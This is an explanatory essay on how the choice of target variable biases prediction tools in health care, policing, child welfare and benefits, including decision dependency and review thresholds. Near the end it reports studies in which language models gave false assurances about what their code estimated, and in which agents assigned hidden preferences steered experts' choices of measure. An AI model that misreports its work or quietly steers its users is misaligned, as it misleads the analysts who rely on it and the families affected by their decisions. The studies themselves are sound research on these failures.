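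Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. A count of conditions is a rough measure, so the team also looked at test results. At the same scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse control of diabetes, worse kidney function, higher cholesterol and more anaemia. Using results from earlier medical studies, the team calculated that the difference in blood pressure alone implied 7.6% higher mortality, and the difference in blood sugar implied 30% higher mortality.

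Both comparisons can be true because Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. This is an estimate of how far $\delta$ differs between the groups. Black patients also had fewer planned operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. The study could not establish why. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor even with insurance, and that some Black patients distrust the health system or meet discrimination in it. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor.

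The team simulated how the gap affected enrolment by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the next white and Black patients in line were equally healthy. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A better tool probably would not produce these percentages, though people often quote them as if it would. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses during the year the tool was meant to predict, which nobody knows at enrolment. It also did not move sicker white patients from below the threshold to above it. The 46.5% shows how large the gap was, but a hospital that changed its target variable should expect a smaller shift.

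### What a different target variable would have done

There were sensible reasons to choose cost. The programme was partly meant to save money, and sicker people generally cost more. The Society of Actuaries compared the accuracy of ten widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. "It's available in many data sets," Obermeyer told Scientific American in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, adding that it needs no cleaning.

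Total cost is a doubtful target even for a developer who wants to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues note that such programmes do not reduce costs overall. The programmes mainly prevent crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. The developer would do better to predict the costs of emergencies and hospital stays, some of which the programme might avoid.

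The team tested this by training three new tools on the same patients, changing only the outcome each one predicted. One predicted total cost, another predicted these avoidable costs, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. The table gives the share of each outcome found among the 3% of patients each tool scored highest.

| Target variable | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
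|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three tools predict all three outcomes reasonably well, and a developer could defend any of them. But the choice almost doubles the share of Black patients in the group. The trade-off between goals is also mild. When the tool predicts chronic conditions instead of total cost, the patients it selects have about 40% more of the illness, while their share of avoidable costs hardly falls (from 18.7% to 18.2%).

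Obermeyer and colleagues call the problem *label choice bias*, meaning the difference between the best possible prediction of what the user wants to know and the prediction of a tool trained on some recorded label. Nobody can measure it directly because the best possible prediction is unobserved. The researchers test for it by training two tools that differ only in the label and checking whether the makeup of the highest-scoring group changes.

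The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company kept the tool's features and training method but replaced the outcome it predicted, future cost, with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

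This is strong evidence that the target variable caused most of the gap, because nothing else changed. It is less clear that the new index measures need well. The test counts chronic conditions, and the index includes a prediction of health, so some improvement was likely. Conditions also enter the records only after a diagnosis. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that people with poor access to care are underdiagnosed. If so, a count of diagnoses understates their need, as cost does, though less severely.

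It is hard to tell how much has changed since, because there seems to be no public count of how many hospitals in 2026 still rank patients by predicted cost. In 2019 the corrected tool was still only planned for a future release, although New York's regulators soon wrote to the company about it. Eight large insurers and two major hospitals declined to comment on the findings to Scientific American. The NIHCM foundation funded the study, and its summary, *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, reports that the researchers offered other organisations free help with their algorithms. Milliman, which sells competing risk scores, has said it is examining its own models for the same bias.

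*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) describes AEquity, a method for detecting the problem with relatively little data. It compares candidate labels by how easily a model learns them for each group. The paper reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, was enough to pick the least biased of the three labels in the table.

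A standard check might not have caught the fault. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional assessment of validity as a reliable, well-measured quantity. This seems right for a check on all patients together, since costs rise with illness across the population. But cost would have failed a check of whether the same cost meant the same amount of illness in each group, which is essentially the check Obermeyer and colleagues carried out.

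### Arrests, appraisals and past hiring

When arrests are used to measure crime, the error depends on where the police go, because an arrest requires an officer as well as an offence. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite two attempts to measure this error. Beckett and colleagues used surveys and street observation to estimate who delivered drugs in Seattle. They found that police arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than white people who did, partly because of where the police concentrated their resources. Cai and colleagues estimated speeding from mobile phone movements and found that some neighbourhoods received more tickets than their speeding would explain.

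Employers have a harder problem, because people disagree about what merit is. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work, where trains and traffic are less reliable, the definition counts against them even if they outperform their colleagues in every other way.

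Many employers use supervisors' ratings instead. A rating is meant to describe a person's work, although it also reflects the supervisor's prejudices. Past hiring decisions are weaker evidence of merit. In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program to sort applications and trained it on admission files from earlier years. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the earlier selectors had. The files recorded which applicants the selectors had liked, and the program could not have learned from them who would make a good doctor.

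### When more information makes a tool worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that when the target variable is a proxy, adding a feature can improve predictions of the proxy but worsen predictions of the intended outcome. Developers are usually advised to include every available feature (the "kitchen sink"), on the theory that training will ignore whatever doesn't help. That advice can fail when the target is a proxy, so adding features may not make up for a poor one.

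Suppose two men were each arrested twice last year. One lives in a heavily policed area, where one offence in five leads to an arrest, and the other in a lightly policed area, where one in ten does. So the first man probably committed about 10 offences, and the second about 20. Suppose also that people drift towards the average of 12 offences a year, so that each man's expected number next year is 6 plus half of last year's.

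| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Offences last year | 10 | 20 |
| Expected offences next year | 11 | 16 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.2 | 1.6 |

A tool that uses only past arrests gives both men the same score. If the developer adds the neighbourhood, the tool correctly predicts that the man in the heavily policed area is more likely to be arrested again, and ranks him as the greater risk, even though he is expected to commit fewer offences. The added data makes the tool better at predicting arrests but worse at ranking the men by how much they are expected to offend.

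The general result compares a tool that uses features $X$ with one that also uses an extra feature $Z$. Both learn to predict the proxy $Y$, and their scores are $\hat{R}_X$ and $\hat{R}_{XZ}$. A slight rearrangement of the theorem that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove gives the change in squared error on the intended outcome:

$$E[(\hat{R}_{XZ}-Y^*)^2] - E[(\hat{R}_X-Y^*)^2] = E[\mathrm{Var}(\hat{R}_{XZ}\mid X)] - 2\,E[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{R}_{XZ},\,Y^*\mid X)].$$

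The variance term measures how much the extra feature, $Z$, spreads out the scores of people who otherwise look the same. It can't be negative, so it can only add to the error. The covariance term measures how far those score differences follow the intended outcome. If they run opposite to the outcome, as they do for the two men, adding $Z$ must increase the error. Adding $Z$ reduces the error only if the differences follow the outcome strongly enough for the covariance term to outweigh the variance term.

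Developers should leave out a single feature that enters the formula linearly if, among people with the same $X$, it goes up with the proxy and down with the intended outcome, or the reverse. They can use the records to check how the feature relates to the proxy, but they usually have to assume how it relates to the intended outcome, because nobody recorded that outcome. If the proxy differs from the intended outcome only by independent random noise, the usual advice to use more information generally holds.

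Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared two tools using data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. One tool used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since the data did not include actual offending, the researchers simulated it under a range of assumptions. The simpler tool predicted offending better if, among people of the same age and record, those arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend again. The fuller tool predicted it better if they were sufficiently more likely to. The study therefore shows that the arrest data cannot settle whether courts should leave neighbourhood out.

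Their other test used a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. Both tools predicted cost, but the fuller one used 150 features and the simpler one used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details such as age and race. The simpler tool enrolled more patients who had at least three chronic conditions in the following year, however many places the programme had. It also enrolled more Black patients. In the invented example, this would mean leaving out last year's bills and scoring Ruth and Helen on their illnesses, which are the same. A hospital that can't get a better target variable may still be able to reduce the harm by removing the features that contribute most to the error.

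### How data scientists choose

Few developers seem to work through conditions like these. Guerdan and colleagues recruited the fifteen data scientists in *Measurement as Bricolage* through their own professional networks and interviewed each for about an hour in late 2023. Each participant first described how the target variable was chosen in a past project. The interviewer then set a hypothetical task, such as predicting which patients would have high "medical acuity". Participants chose among several recorded outcomes, saw how accurately a model could predict each one, and could then reconsider their choice.

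"Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with whatever materials are at hand. The participants weighed the validity of a target against how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, what it would cost to collect, and whether it would work at other sites. If a target fell short, they borrowed one from an earlier project, combined several outcomes, adjusted the definition, or switched to another outcome.

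Participants sometimes chose an outcome because it was easier to predict. One wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease. That was hard to predict, so the participant switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the blood measurements already in the data. But kidney function was defined partly by the same sort of measurement that the model used as an input, so the better performance may have meant little. The participant was demonstrating a method and would have worried more about this in a tool for a clinic. Others also said they were less strict when less was at stake.

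In some other cases, participants chose a simpler outcome. One who worked on educational software had a model that combined several signs of student engagement, and thought the combination was more valid than any single sign. Colleagues distrusted the model when its results suggested that their new features had not worked, and the participant went back to a single outcome that they regarded as hard data.

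Some participants took great care over validity. One, working on animal diseases, went through written clinical notes with a vet, found the animals that the current definition misclassified, and revised the definition 20 to 30 times. Another had proper reading tests for only a few schools, so they used pupils' performance on an early software lesson as the target and checked it against those tests. A third stopped a project on coeliac disease, even though the model's accuracy figures were good, after noticing that only patients who had already looked ill to a doctor had test results.

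Checking a target that is cheap to measure against a small set of better measurements should be more common. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend something similar. A hospital that can't afford to examine every patient can examine a few hundred. That may be too few to train a tool, but it could be enough to compare target variables or decide which features to drop.

### Is a flawed proxy better than unaided judgement?

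Human judgement is biased too, so a tool that predicts a flawed proxy may still improve on it. *Ground(less) Truth* acknowledges a long line of research in which simple statistical formulas predict outcomes better than experts do. If a tool trained to predict cost finds sick patients more often than busy doctors would, a hospital that stops using it because cost is an imperfect proxy may leave its patients worse off.

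Much of that research cannot settle the question, because it scores both people and tools against the recorded proxy. If a study measures success by patients' costs, a doctor who selects patients by need will score worse than a tool that selects them by cost, even though need may be the better criterion.

In the hospital study, the patients actually enrolled made up 1.3% of the sample and had 3.3% of all the active chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that enrolling the same number strictly in order of predicted cost would have covered 4.7%. Selecting patients by this flawed proxy alone would have covered more illness than the hospital's process did, although the Black share of those enrolled would have fallen from 19.2% to 17.2%. The doctors' discretion doesn't seem to have added much to the share of conditions covered, since a random draw among patients with the same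 scores would have covered 3.4%.

These figures partly support the case for the tool. But the doctors had its help, because they saw patients whom it had already referred. Enrolment also depended on administrative matters, such as which clinic a patient used and whether the patient lived in a nursing home. And a doctor may reasonably choose a patient with two conditions who would benefit from the programme over one with six who would not.

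A fairer comparison would need a measure of the intended outcome that is independent of both the tool and the staff. The hospital could draw a random sample of patients, including some with low scores, and ask independent clinicians to assess their needs without seeing the scores. It could then compare the tool's list of patients with an equally long list chosen by doctors working without it, checking how much need each covers overall and for each group. If the tool's list covers more need in total but less among Black patients, the hospital must again decide how much weight to give each.

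Where nobody can observe the intended outcome, as with most crime, the evidence has to be indirect. *Ground(less) Truth* suggests training a tool on one proxy and testing it on others. For example, a child-welfare tool that predicts repeat referrals should also be fairly good at identifying children who later go to hospital with injuries. Analysts can calculate how large the error in the proxy would have to be before the tool lost its advantage over human judgement. The case for the tool is strong if arrests would have to overstate crime tenfold in one neighbourhood to reverse the result, but weak if a 10% overstatement would be enough. Liu and colleagues think judging the effect of risk assessments on crime itself may require new ways of collecting data.

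Beating unaided judgement is a low standard when a better target variable is available. The same calculation that gave 4.7% for predicted cost gave 7.6% for predicted chronic conditions, with 29.2% of the places going to Black patients. The hospital already had the records it needed to train a tool to predict chronic conditions.

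## Learning from outcomes that past decisions have changed

Even when a target variable measures the right thing, a tool trained on it can make misleading predictions, because somebody may already have acted on the cases in the training data. In the Melbourne programme, for example, if weekly phone calls keep patients out of hospital, their records will show few admissions. A new version of the tool trained on those records would rate similar patients as low risk, and the hospital might then stop offering them the calls. Researchers call this effect of past decisions on recorded outcomes *decision dependency*. Unlike label choice bias, it would remain even if the hospital used a better label, such as a perfect count of avoidable admissions.

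### Screening reports about children

The problem is easiest to see in child welfare. American agencies run hotlines for reports of suspected abuse or neglect. A worker either *screens in* each report, which leads to an investigation and perhaps services for the family, or *screens it out*. Coston and colleagues describe the worker's task as judging how likely a child is to be in immediate danger or to suffer long-term neglect if the agency takes no further action.

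The best-known tool for this is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, built for the Pennsylvania county that includes Pittsburgh. It scores the risk that the authorities will later remove a child from home. Coston and colleagues cite a check by Vaithianathan and co-authors, who found that children with higher scores were also more likely to go to hospital with an injury, and concluded that foster care placement was a reasonable proxy for harm. This is decent evidence for the proxy, but it doesn't settle the worker's question. A placement usually follows an investigation, so it depends partly on the screening decision, and the hospital visits also came after whatever the agency had done for the family.

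Zhang and Coston use a simpler outcome, a new report about the same child within six months (a *re-referral*). Let $X$ stand for what the agency knows when a report arrives, such as the number of earlier reports. Let $T$ be 1 if the worker screens the report in and 0 if not, and let $Y$ be 1 if there is a re-referral and 0 if not. Every child has a $Y(0)$, the value $Y$ would take if the agency screened the report out. $Y(0)$ is the recorded outcome if the agency did screen the report out, but nobody can observe it if the agency screened the report in.

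The worker needs to know $E[Y(0) \mid X]$, the risk without intervention. A tool trained in the ordinary way on all past reports estimates $E[Y \mid X]$, the re-referral rate under the agency's past mix of decisions. That rate is useful for tasks such as forecasting next year's calls if nothing changes, but it is a poor guide to who needs help because it already includes the effects of the agency's past interventions.

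If the families that the agency helped were otherwise similar to the ones with the same $X$ that it did not, the difference between the two quantities is

$$E[Y(0) \mid X] - E[Y \mid X] = \Pr(T=1 \mid X)\,\big(E[Y(0) \mid X] - E[Y(1) \mid X]\big),$$

where $Y(1)$ is the outcome with intervention. The records understate the risk by the share of families helped, multiplied by how much the help reduced their risk. The error is therefore largest for the kind of family that the agency helped often and successfully. (An investigation could also raise re-referrals, since more professionals then see the family, and the records would in that case overstate the risk.)

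Here is an invented example with two groups of 1,000 reports.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports screened in and helped | 800 | 0 |
| Re-referrals among these | 160 (20%) | – |
| Reports screened out | 200 | 1,000 |
| Re-referrals among these | 120 (60%) | 350 (35%) |
| **Re-referral rate in the records** | **28%** | **35%** |
| **Risk without help** | **60%** | **35%** |

A tool trained on these records estimates the risk at 28% for group A and 35% for group B, so it ranks B first. Group A's risk without help is 60%, but 80% of its families were helped, which lowered their risk by 40 points and the group's average by 32. An ordinary accuracy test would not detect this problem.

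Suppose the agency can help 800 families a year and moves all of its help to group B on the tool's advice. Group A then has 600 re-referrals. Even if the help prevented every re-referral among the group B families who got it, 70 of the 200 who didn't would still have one. The total would be 670, up from 630 before the tool arrived. A tool retrained on that year's records alone would put group A first again. Help would then move back to group A, and the next version would repeat the original mistake.

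### Two ways to estimate the risk without help

One remedy is to train the tool only on the reports that the agency screened out. This works if

$$E[Y(0) \mid X] = E[Y(0) \mid X, T=0] = E[Y \mid X, T=0].$$

The first step assumes *conditional ignorability*: among families with the same $X$, the agency's decision was unrelated to how they would have fared without help. The second step assumes *consistency*: the recorded outcome of a screened-out family is its $Y(0)$. In the example, 120 of the 200 screened-out families in group A were re-referred, which gives the correct 60%.

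A variant trains on all the reports with $T$ as a feature, then sets $T$ to 0 when making predictions. This uses more of the data, but the model must learn how the effect of help varies between families. If its formula assumes that help lowers every family's risk equally, its predictions for some families will be wrong.

The other remedy is *inverse-propensity weighting*. Let $p_0(X) = \Pr(T=0 \mid X)$ be the chance that the agency screened out a report with features $X$. The developer gives each screened-out case a weight of $1/p_0(X)$ and each screened-in case a weight of zero. Writing $w$ for the weight,

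$$E[Y(0) \mid X] = E[wY(0) \mid X] = E[wY \mid X].$$

In group A, $p_0$ is 0.2, so each screened-out family counts five times, once for itself and once for each of four similar families that got help. The 120 re-referrals become 600 out of 1,000, which is 60% again.

The methods must agree when there are only two groups, but they can differ when there are dozens of features, because no formula fits every kind of family equally well. A model trained on screened-out reports fits best for the families that workers usually screened out, who are unlikely to be those at greatest risk. Weighting makes the training data resemble the full set of reports, but the developer first has to estimate how workers made their past decisions, and any error in that estimate carries over into the weights. Weighting is also unstable when $p_0(X)$ is small. If workers screened out only one in 100 reports of some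 kind, each screened-out report of that kind counts as 100, so a few unusual cases can change the result substantially.

### How the remedies fail

Both methods depend on conditional ignorability, which is easy to doubt in child welfare. A hotline worker may hear a child crying, or notice that the caller seems to be pursuing a grudge, and base the decision on that without recording it. Suppose workers screened out the 200 reports in group A that sounded least worrying, and only 60 of those families had a re-referral. The group's average risk could still be 60%, if the 800 families who got help would have had a risk of 67.5% without it. But both methods would estimate group A's risk at 30%, below group B's 35%, so the tool would still rank the groups wrongly.

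Workers' skill makes this problem worse. If they had chosen at random whom to help, the 200 screened-out families would have been typical of the group. The more successfully workers use information that isn't in the records, the less a developer can learn about the other families from the screened-out ones.

The records alone cannot show whether the assumption holds. An agency can ask its workers what they listen for and start recording it. It could also decide a small share of borderline cases at random, which would make the families comparable, but that is hard to defend when a child may be in danger.

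The methods also need *overlap*, which means the data must include some screened-out cases of every kind for which the tool will make predictions. An agency that has always investigated reports about newborn babies has no record of what happens when it doesn't. Weighting would then require dividing by zero, which alerts the developer to the problem. A model trained on screened-out reports will still produce a score for a newborn, by extrapolating from older children, without alerting the developer.

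Consistency may fail if the meaning of "screened out" has changed, for example if workers used to give these families the number of a local charity and no longer do. Zhang and Coston also assume that helping one person does not affect another's outcome. That seems doubtful for jobseekers, because someone who gets training may take a vacancy that an untrained neighbour would otherwise have filled.

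Even a correct estimate of $E[Y(0) \mid X]$ shows only who is at most risk without help, and an agency might prefer to rank people by how much they would benefit from it. Still, a child-welfare agency with good records of past decisions can at least try to estimate this risk. Zhang and Coston studied decision dependency partly because it has a concrete fix under suitable conditions, unlike error in a proxy.

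### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Past decisions can also leave outcomes unrecorded. A lender's tool needs to predict $Y(1)$, whether an applicant would repay if the lender granted the loan, but the lender has repayment records only for applicants it approved.

Suppose 1,000 people with irregular earnings applied for loans. The lender approved 200 of them, mostly people whose savings had impressed a loan officer, and 180 repaid. If a developer deletes the 800 rows with blank outcomes, the tool learns to expect 90% repayment from people with irregular earnings. Deleting those rows is the first remedy above with the decisions reversed, $E[Y(1) \mid X] = E[Y \mid X, T=1]$, so it needs the same assumptions, even though it looks like routine tidying. If the features don't include savings, and the other 800 applicants would have repaid 60% of the time, the tool's prediction is too high, because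 the true rate is 66%.

A developer who instead fills the blanks with "did not repay" gets a repayment rate of 18% and trains the tool to copy the old refusals. Without any assumption about the 800 missing outcomes, the records only narrow the true rate to between 18% and 98%.

Courts face the same difficulty over release before trial. Coston and colleagues describe how a judge has to consider how likely a defendant is, if released, to miss the trial or be arrested for a new crime. Defendants held in jail can do neither. If a developer recorded them as having attended court and avoided arrest, the tool would learn to give low risk ratings to the people judges considered most risky.

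An error can persist indefinitely when the outcomes that would reveal it are missing. A lender that never lends to people in a certain trade will never learn that they would repay. It can find out by approving a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse. Some of them will default, but the lender can cap its losses in advance, so this experiment is much easier to justify than deciding a child's case at random.

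### What language models do with the problem

Developers increasingly ask language models to write their analysis code, so it matters whether the models detect when past decisions have changed the outcomes in the data. Zhang and Coston tested this in the experiment cited earlier. Each request for code described a prediction task, listed the variables and showed ten example rows. The researchers tested six models in August 2026 and five newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in September. They ran each version of a request 30 times on every model, producing 9,240 responses.

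The child-welfare records were synthetic, with screening and re-referral rates modelled on Allegheny County's. The healthcare task used synthetic hospital data released by Obermeyer and colleagues, and the right target was a patient's expected cost without enrolment in the care programme. The employment task used data from an American job-training scheme, and the target was a person's expected earnings without the training.

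The seven versions of the request gave different amounts of guidance. One gave only the basic task. Three explained in ordinary language how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions; of these, one left the target implicit, one stated it briefly and one defined it more fully. A fifth version gave the target in mathematical notation and told the model to assume conditional ignorability. A sixth told the model to train on untreated cases and explained why. The seventh combined the formal target, the assumption and the training procedure. Zhang and Coston counted the code as suitable if it used either of the two remedies or the variant with $T$ as a feature. The table gives the percentage of responses with suitable code.

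| Guidance in the request | Child welfare, older models | Healthcare, older | Employment, older | Child welfare, newer models | Healthcare, newer | Employment, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 | 23 | 2 | 78 |
| Practical setting | 51 | 57 | 51 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Setting and brief target | 56 | 67 | 79 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Setting and fuller target | 68 | 72 | 78 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
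| Formal target and assumption | 93 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Procedure | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Target, assumption and procedure | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Results varied widely around these averages. Of the 34 suitable child-welfare responses that the newer models gave without guidance, Opus 5.5 wrote 24 and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote seven. The other three models wrote only three in 90 attempts between them. Both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 were right every time on the employment task. Zhang and Coston suspect that this is because the employment data are well known among researchers who study cause and effect, so the models may have been trained on them. If so, 78% overstates how well the models would do with an agency's own records.

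Many responses described the problem but left it in the code. Without guidance, the newer models did this in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of healthcare responses and 14% of employment responses. Among these responses, 63 of 86 in child welfare, 25 of 60 in healthcare and all 21 in employment included a warning that the predictions did not represent outcomes without intervention. Analysts could act on this warning if they read the explanation, but they will miss it if they only run the code.

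A false assurance is more dangerous. In one response, the AI trained a model on both screened-in and screened-out reports, then told the user that the model ranked cases by what their risk would be if the agency did not screen them in. The older AI models made similar misleading claims in 8.1% of responses to the three plain-language requests, and in 3.8% without guidance. For the newer models, the figures were 0.15% and 1.1%.

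Code that follows the right procedure can still give wrong answers if its assumptions fail, and the models' responses seldom mentioned those assumptions. When the request specified training on untreated cases, only 2.4% of suitable responses from the older models and 21% from the newer models named any assumption the procedure needs. A hotline manager who has never heard of conditional ignorability would have no reason to ask whether workers base decisions on information they don't record.

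The low scores should be read with some caution. Zhang and Coston did not give the task to human analysts, who might also have trained on every row. A language model scored the responses, though its scores for the newer models' code matched a human author's in 104 of 105 cases checked. The scores also reflect which procedure was used, not how large an error resulted. Only about 0.9% of the patients in the healthcare data were in the programme, so if enrolment saved $5,000 a patient, training on everyone would lower the average prediction by about $45. For a type of patient of whom 30% had enrolled, it would lower the prediction by $1,500. The child-welfare result is more worrying, because agencies screen in a much larger share of reports.

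The most useful finding for an agency is probably that the newer models almost always wrote suitable code when the request explained plainly how the intervention worked, even though it left the target implicit. They did so in 448 of 450 responses. An experienced caseworker could write that explanation without knowing statistics, but an analyst who receives only a spreadsheet from another department may not realise that it is worth including.

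### When the analyst follows the agent

An expert who reviews the code should catch a badly chosen target. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure. Anthropic researchers Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, in which 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) worked with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The practitioners had to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to continue it.

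Along the way, the participants chose an outcome measure, a method of comparison, which farms to cover and how to weight the data. Each of these four decisions had two defensible options. In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), the options for the outcome measure were crop yield per hectare and yield per dollar of operating costs. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the participants did not know it had an assigned preference.

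Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report on the trial, gives rates of 90% for weighting, 82% for the comparison method and 81% for coverage, all below the 92% already mentioned for the outcome measure. So the experts deferred most often on the outcome measure, the choice that most directly defined success.

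Some participants may have had no opinion to begin with. But Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian account, reports that participants who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued against it, compared with 6% when the agent agreed with them.

The agent had a smaller and less certain effect on the final recommendation. Mediafax reports that 54% of participants recommended extending the programme to all farms when the agent favoured that, against 36% when it did not. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the overall effect on recommendations narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance in the main analysis (p = 0.069, one-sided test). By that stage participants had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, which left less room for persuasion. But the estimate came from the earlier decisions.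 In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the programme from the agent's assigned preferences on those four decisions, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common answer. An agent that influences the choice of measure may therefore influence the conclusion without arguing about it.

TecnoAndroid also objects that people who follow a sound argument for a defensible option have not given up their own judgement. That is fair, and it means the 86% is not an error rate. Obozrevatel adds that the researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, so the influence in ordinary work may be weaker. The agents may even have improved the work. Mediafax reports that three of the 50 participants who used an agent made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who worked without one,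 though those 11 had chosen to work alone and were less experienced on average.

The objection is less reassuring when the choice concerns a public programme. Yield per hectare and yield per dollar are both reasonable measures, but they reward different farms, just as selecting patients by total cost or by chronic conditions picks out different people. The data cannot show which measure is right, so an analyst who is persuaded by an argument for one of them is making a policy decision, which in the trial was made by a coin toss.

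An outsider would also have difficulty learning what had happened. When participants justified their decisions afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. If an agency's files record only the analyst's stated reasons, a reader may mistake a language model's preference for a professional judgement.

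### Building public tools with AI help

Neither experiment observed an agency building a real tool, and it isn't clear how many agencies work this way. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) found that 20% of 1,260 social scientists surveyed early that year had adopted coding agents, but this is weak evidence about government departments. Still, the experiments suggest that human review is weak protection if it begins after the model has made its proposal. In Zhang and Coston's trial, the models often started from the wrong quantity when nobody specified one, and in the other trial, the analysts mostly accepted the agent's choice.

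The trial offered only reasonable options, so its participants might be more sceptical of a wrong one. TecnoAndroid describes other experiments, by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, in which an AI gave 3,132 people deliberately wrong suggestions for hard questions. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without the AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. These people were not analysts reviewing code, so the comparison is loose, but the results give no reason to expect people to spot a bad suggestion unaided.

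As a precaution, the agency can write down exactly what it wants to predict before anyone opens the agent. "Predict re-referral" is too vague, so the agency could write "predict re-referral within six months if we screen the report out", which names the outcome and the decision it depends on. Zhang and Coston advise analysts to state also which records the model should learn from and which assumptions justify using them. Afterwards, a reviewer should check the code rather than rely on the explanation, to see which columns it uses, which rows it trains on, how it weights them and how it produces a prediction. Zhang and Coston haven't tested whether this advice improves practice.

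Better models will probably make some of these checks unnecessary. The newest ones already do far better without guidance than those tested a month earlier. But hotline workers respond to the tone of a caller's voice, and no model can learn that from a spreadsheet, so the agency will still have to supply that kind of knowledge.

When two outcome measures are both defensible, an agency could borrow the design of the Anthropic trial and run the agent twice, instructing it to argue for a different measure each time, then compare the two lists of families. If the lists are nearly the same, the choice of measure hardly matters. If they differ a great deal, the person responsible for the programme should choose after reading both arguments.

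## Turning a score into a decision

Suppose the agency has chosen its outcome, and its tool correctly estimates that one family has a 30% risk of re-referral if nobody helps. A worker still has to decide whether 30% is high enough to justify a visit. That depends on how much a visit would achieve, how much it would cost the agency, and how much it would upset a family that didn't need one, none of which the prediction includes.

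### A threshold for benefit reviews

A benefits agency faces a version of this decision that is easier to put into numbers. It has to choose which claims to review for errors. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim contains an error. A review costs the agency $C$ whatever it finds. If the claim is wrong, correcting it brings a gain of $B$. If the claim is right, the review has done harm $H$ to a person who gave no cause for it, in lost hours, worry and perhaps a late payment. Leaving the claim alone counts as zero. The expected value of a review is then

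$$p(B - C) + (1-p)(-C-H) = pB - C - (1-p)H,$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{C+H}{B+H}.$$

If $B$ = £1,000 and $C$ = £100, an agency that ignores the harm ($H$ = 0) should review every claim with more than a 10% chance of error. For an agency that puts the harm at £200, the threshold rises to 300/1,200, or 25%. A person whose claim has an 18% chance of error gets a letter from the first agency but not from the second, though both use the same tool and accept its prediction.

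$H$ can also differ between people. A review may take an office worker an hour, while someone with a severe mental illness may need weeks of help from a relative. If $H$ is £600 for the second person, the threshold for their claim is about 44%. An agency that uses a single threshold either assumes that reviews are equally hard on everyone or has decided to ignore the difference, perhaps because people could exploit it too easily.

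Setting $B$ also involves a judgement. When an agency recovers £1,000 from a claimant, taxpayers gain £1,000 and a household that may be poor loses it. If $H$ is £200, someone who thinks this transfer is worth only £500 to society would set the threshold at 300/700, or 43%. When a review finds that a claimant has been underpaid, the claimant gains, and a welfare function that favours poorer people would give that gain extra weight.

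The size of the error matters as much as its probability. For example, one claim might have a 40% chance of a £200 error and another a 15% chance of a £2,000 error. Even if $H$ is 0, reviewing the first loses £20 on average and reviewing the second gains £200. A tool that predicts only whether a claim is wrong will rank the first one higher, and so will a manager whose performance target is the share of reviews that find an error.

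The formula also works only if $p$ is an accurate probability. A tool can rank claims well and still overstate every risk. If it reports 25% when the true figure is 15%, an agency that trusts the score will open many reviews that do more harm than good by the agency's own standards.

### The Universal Credit test

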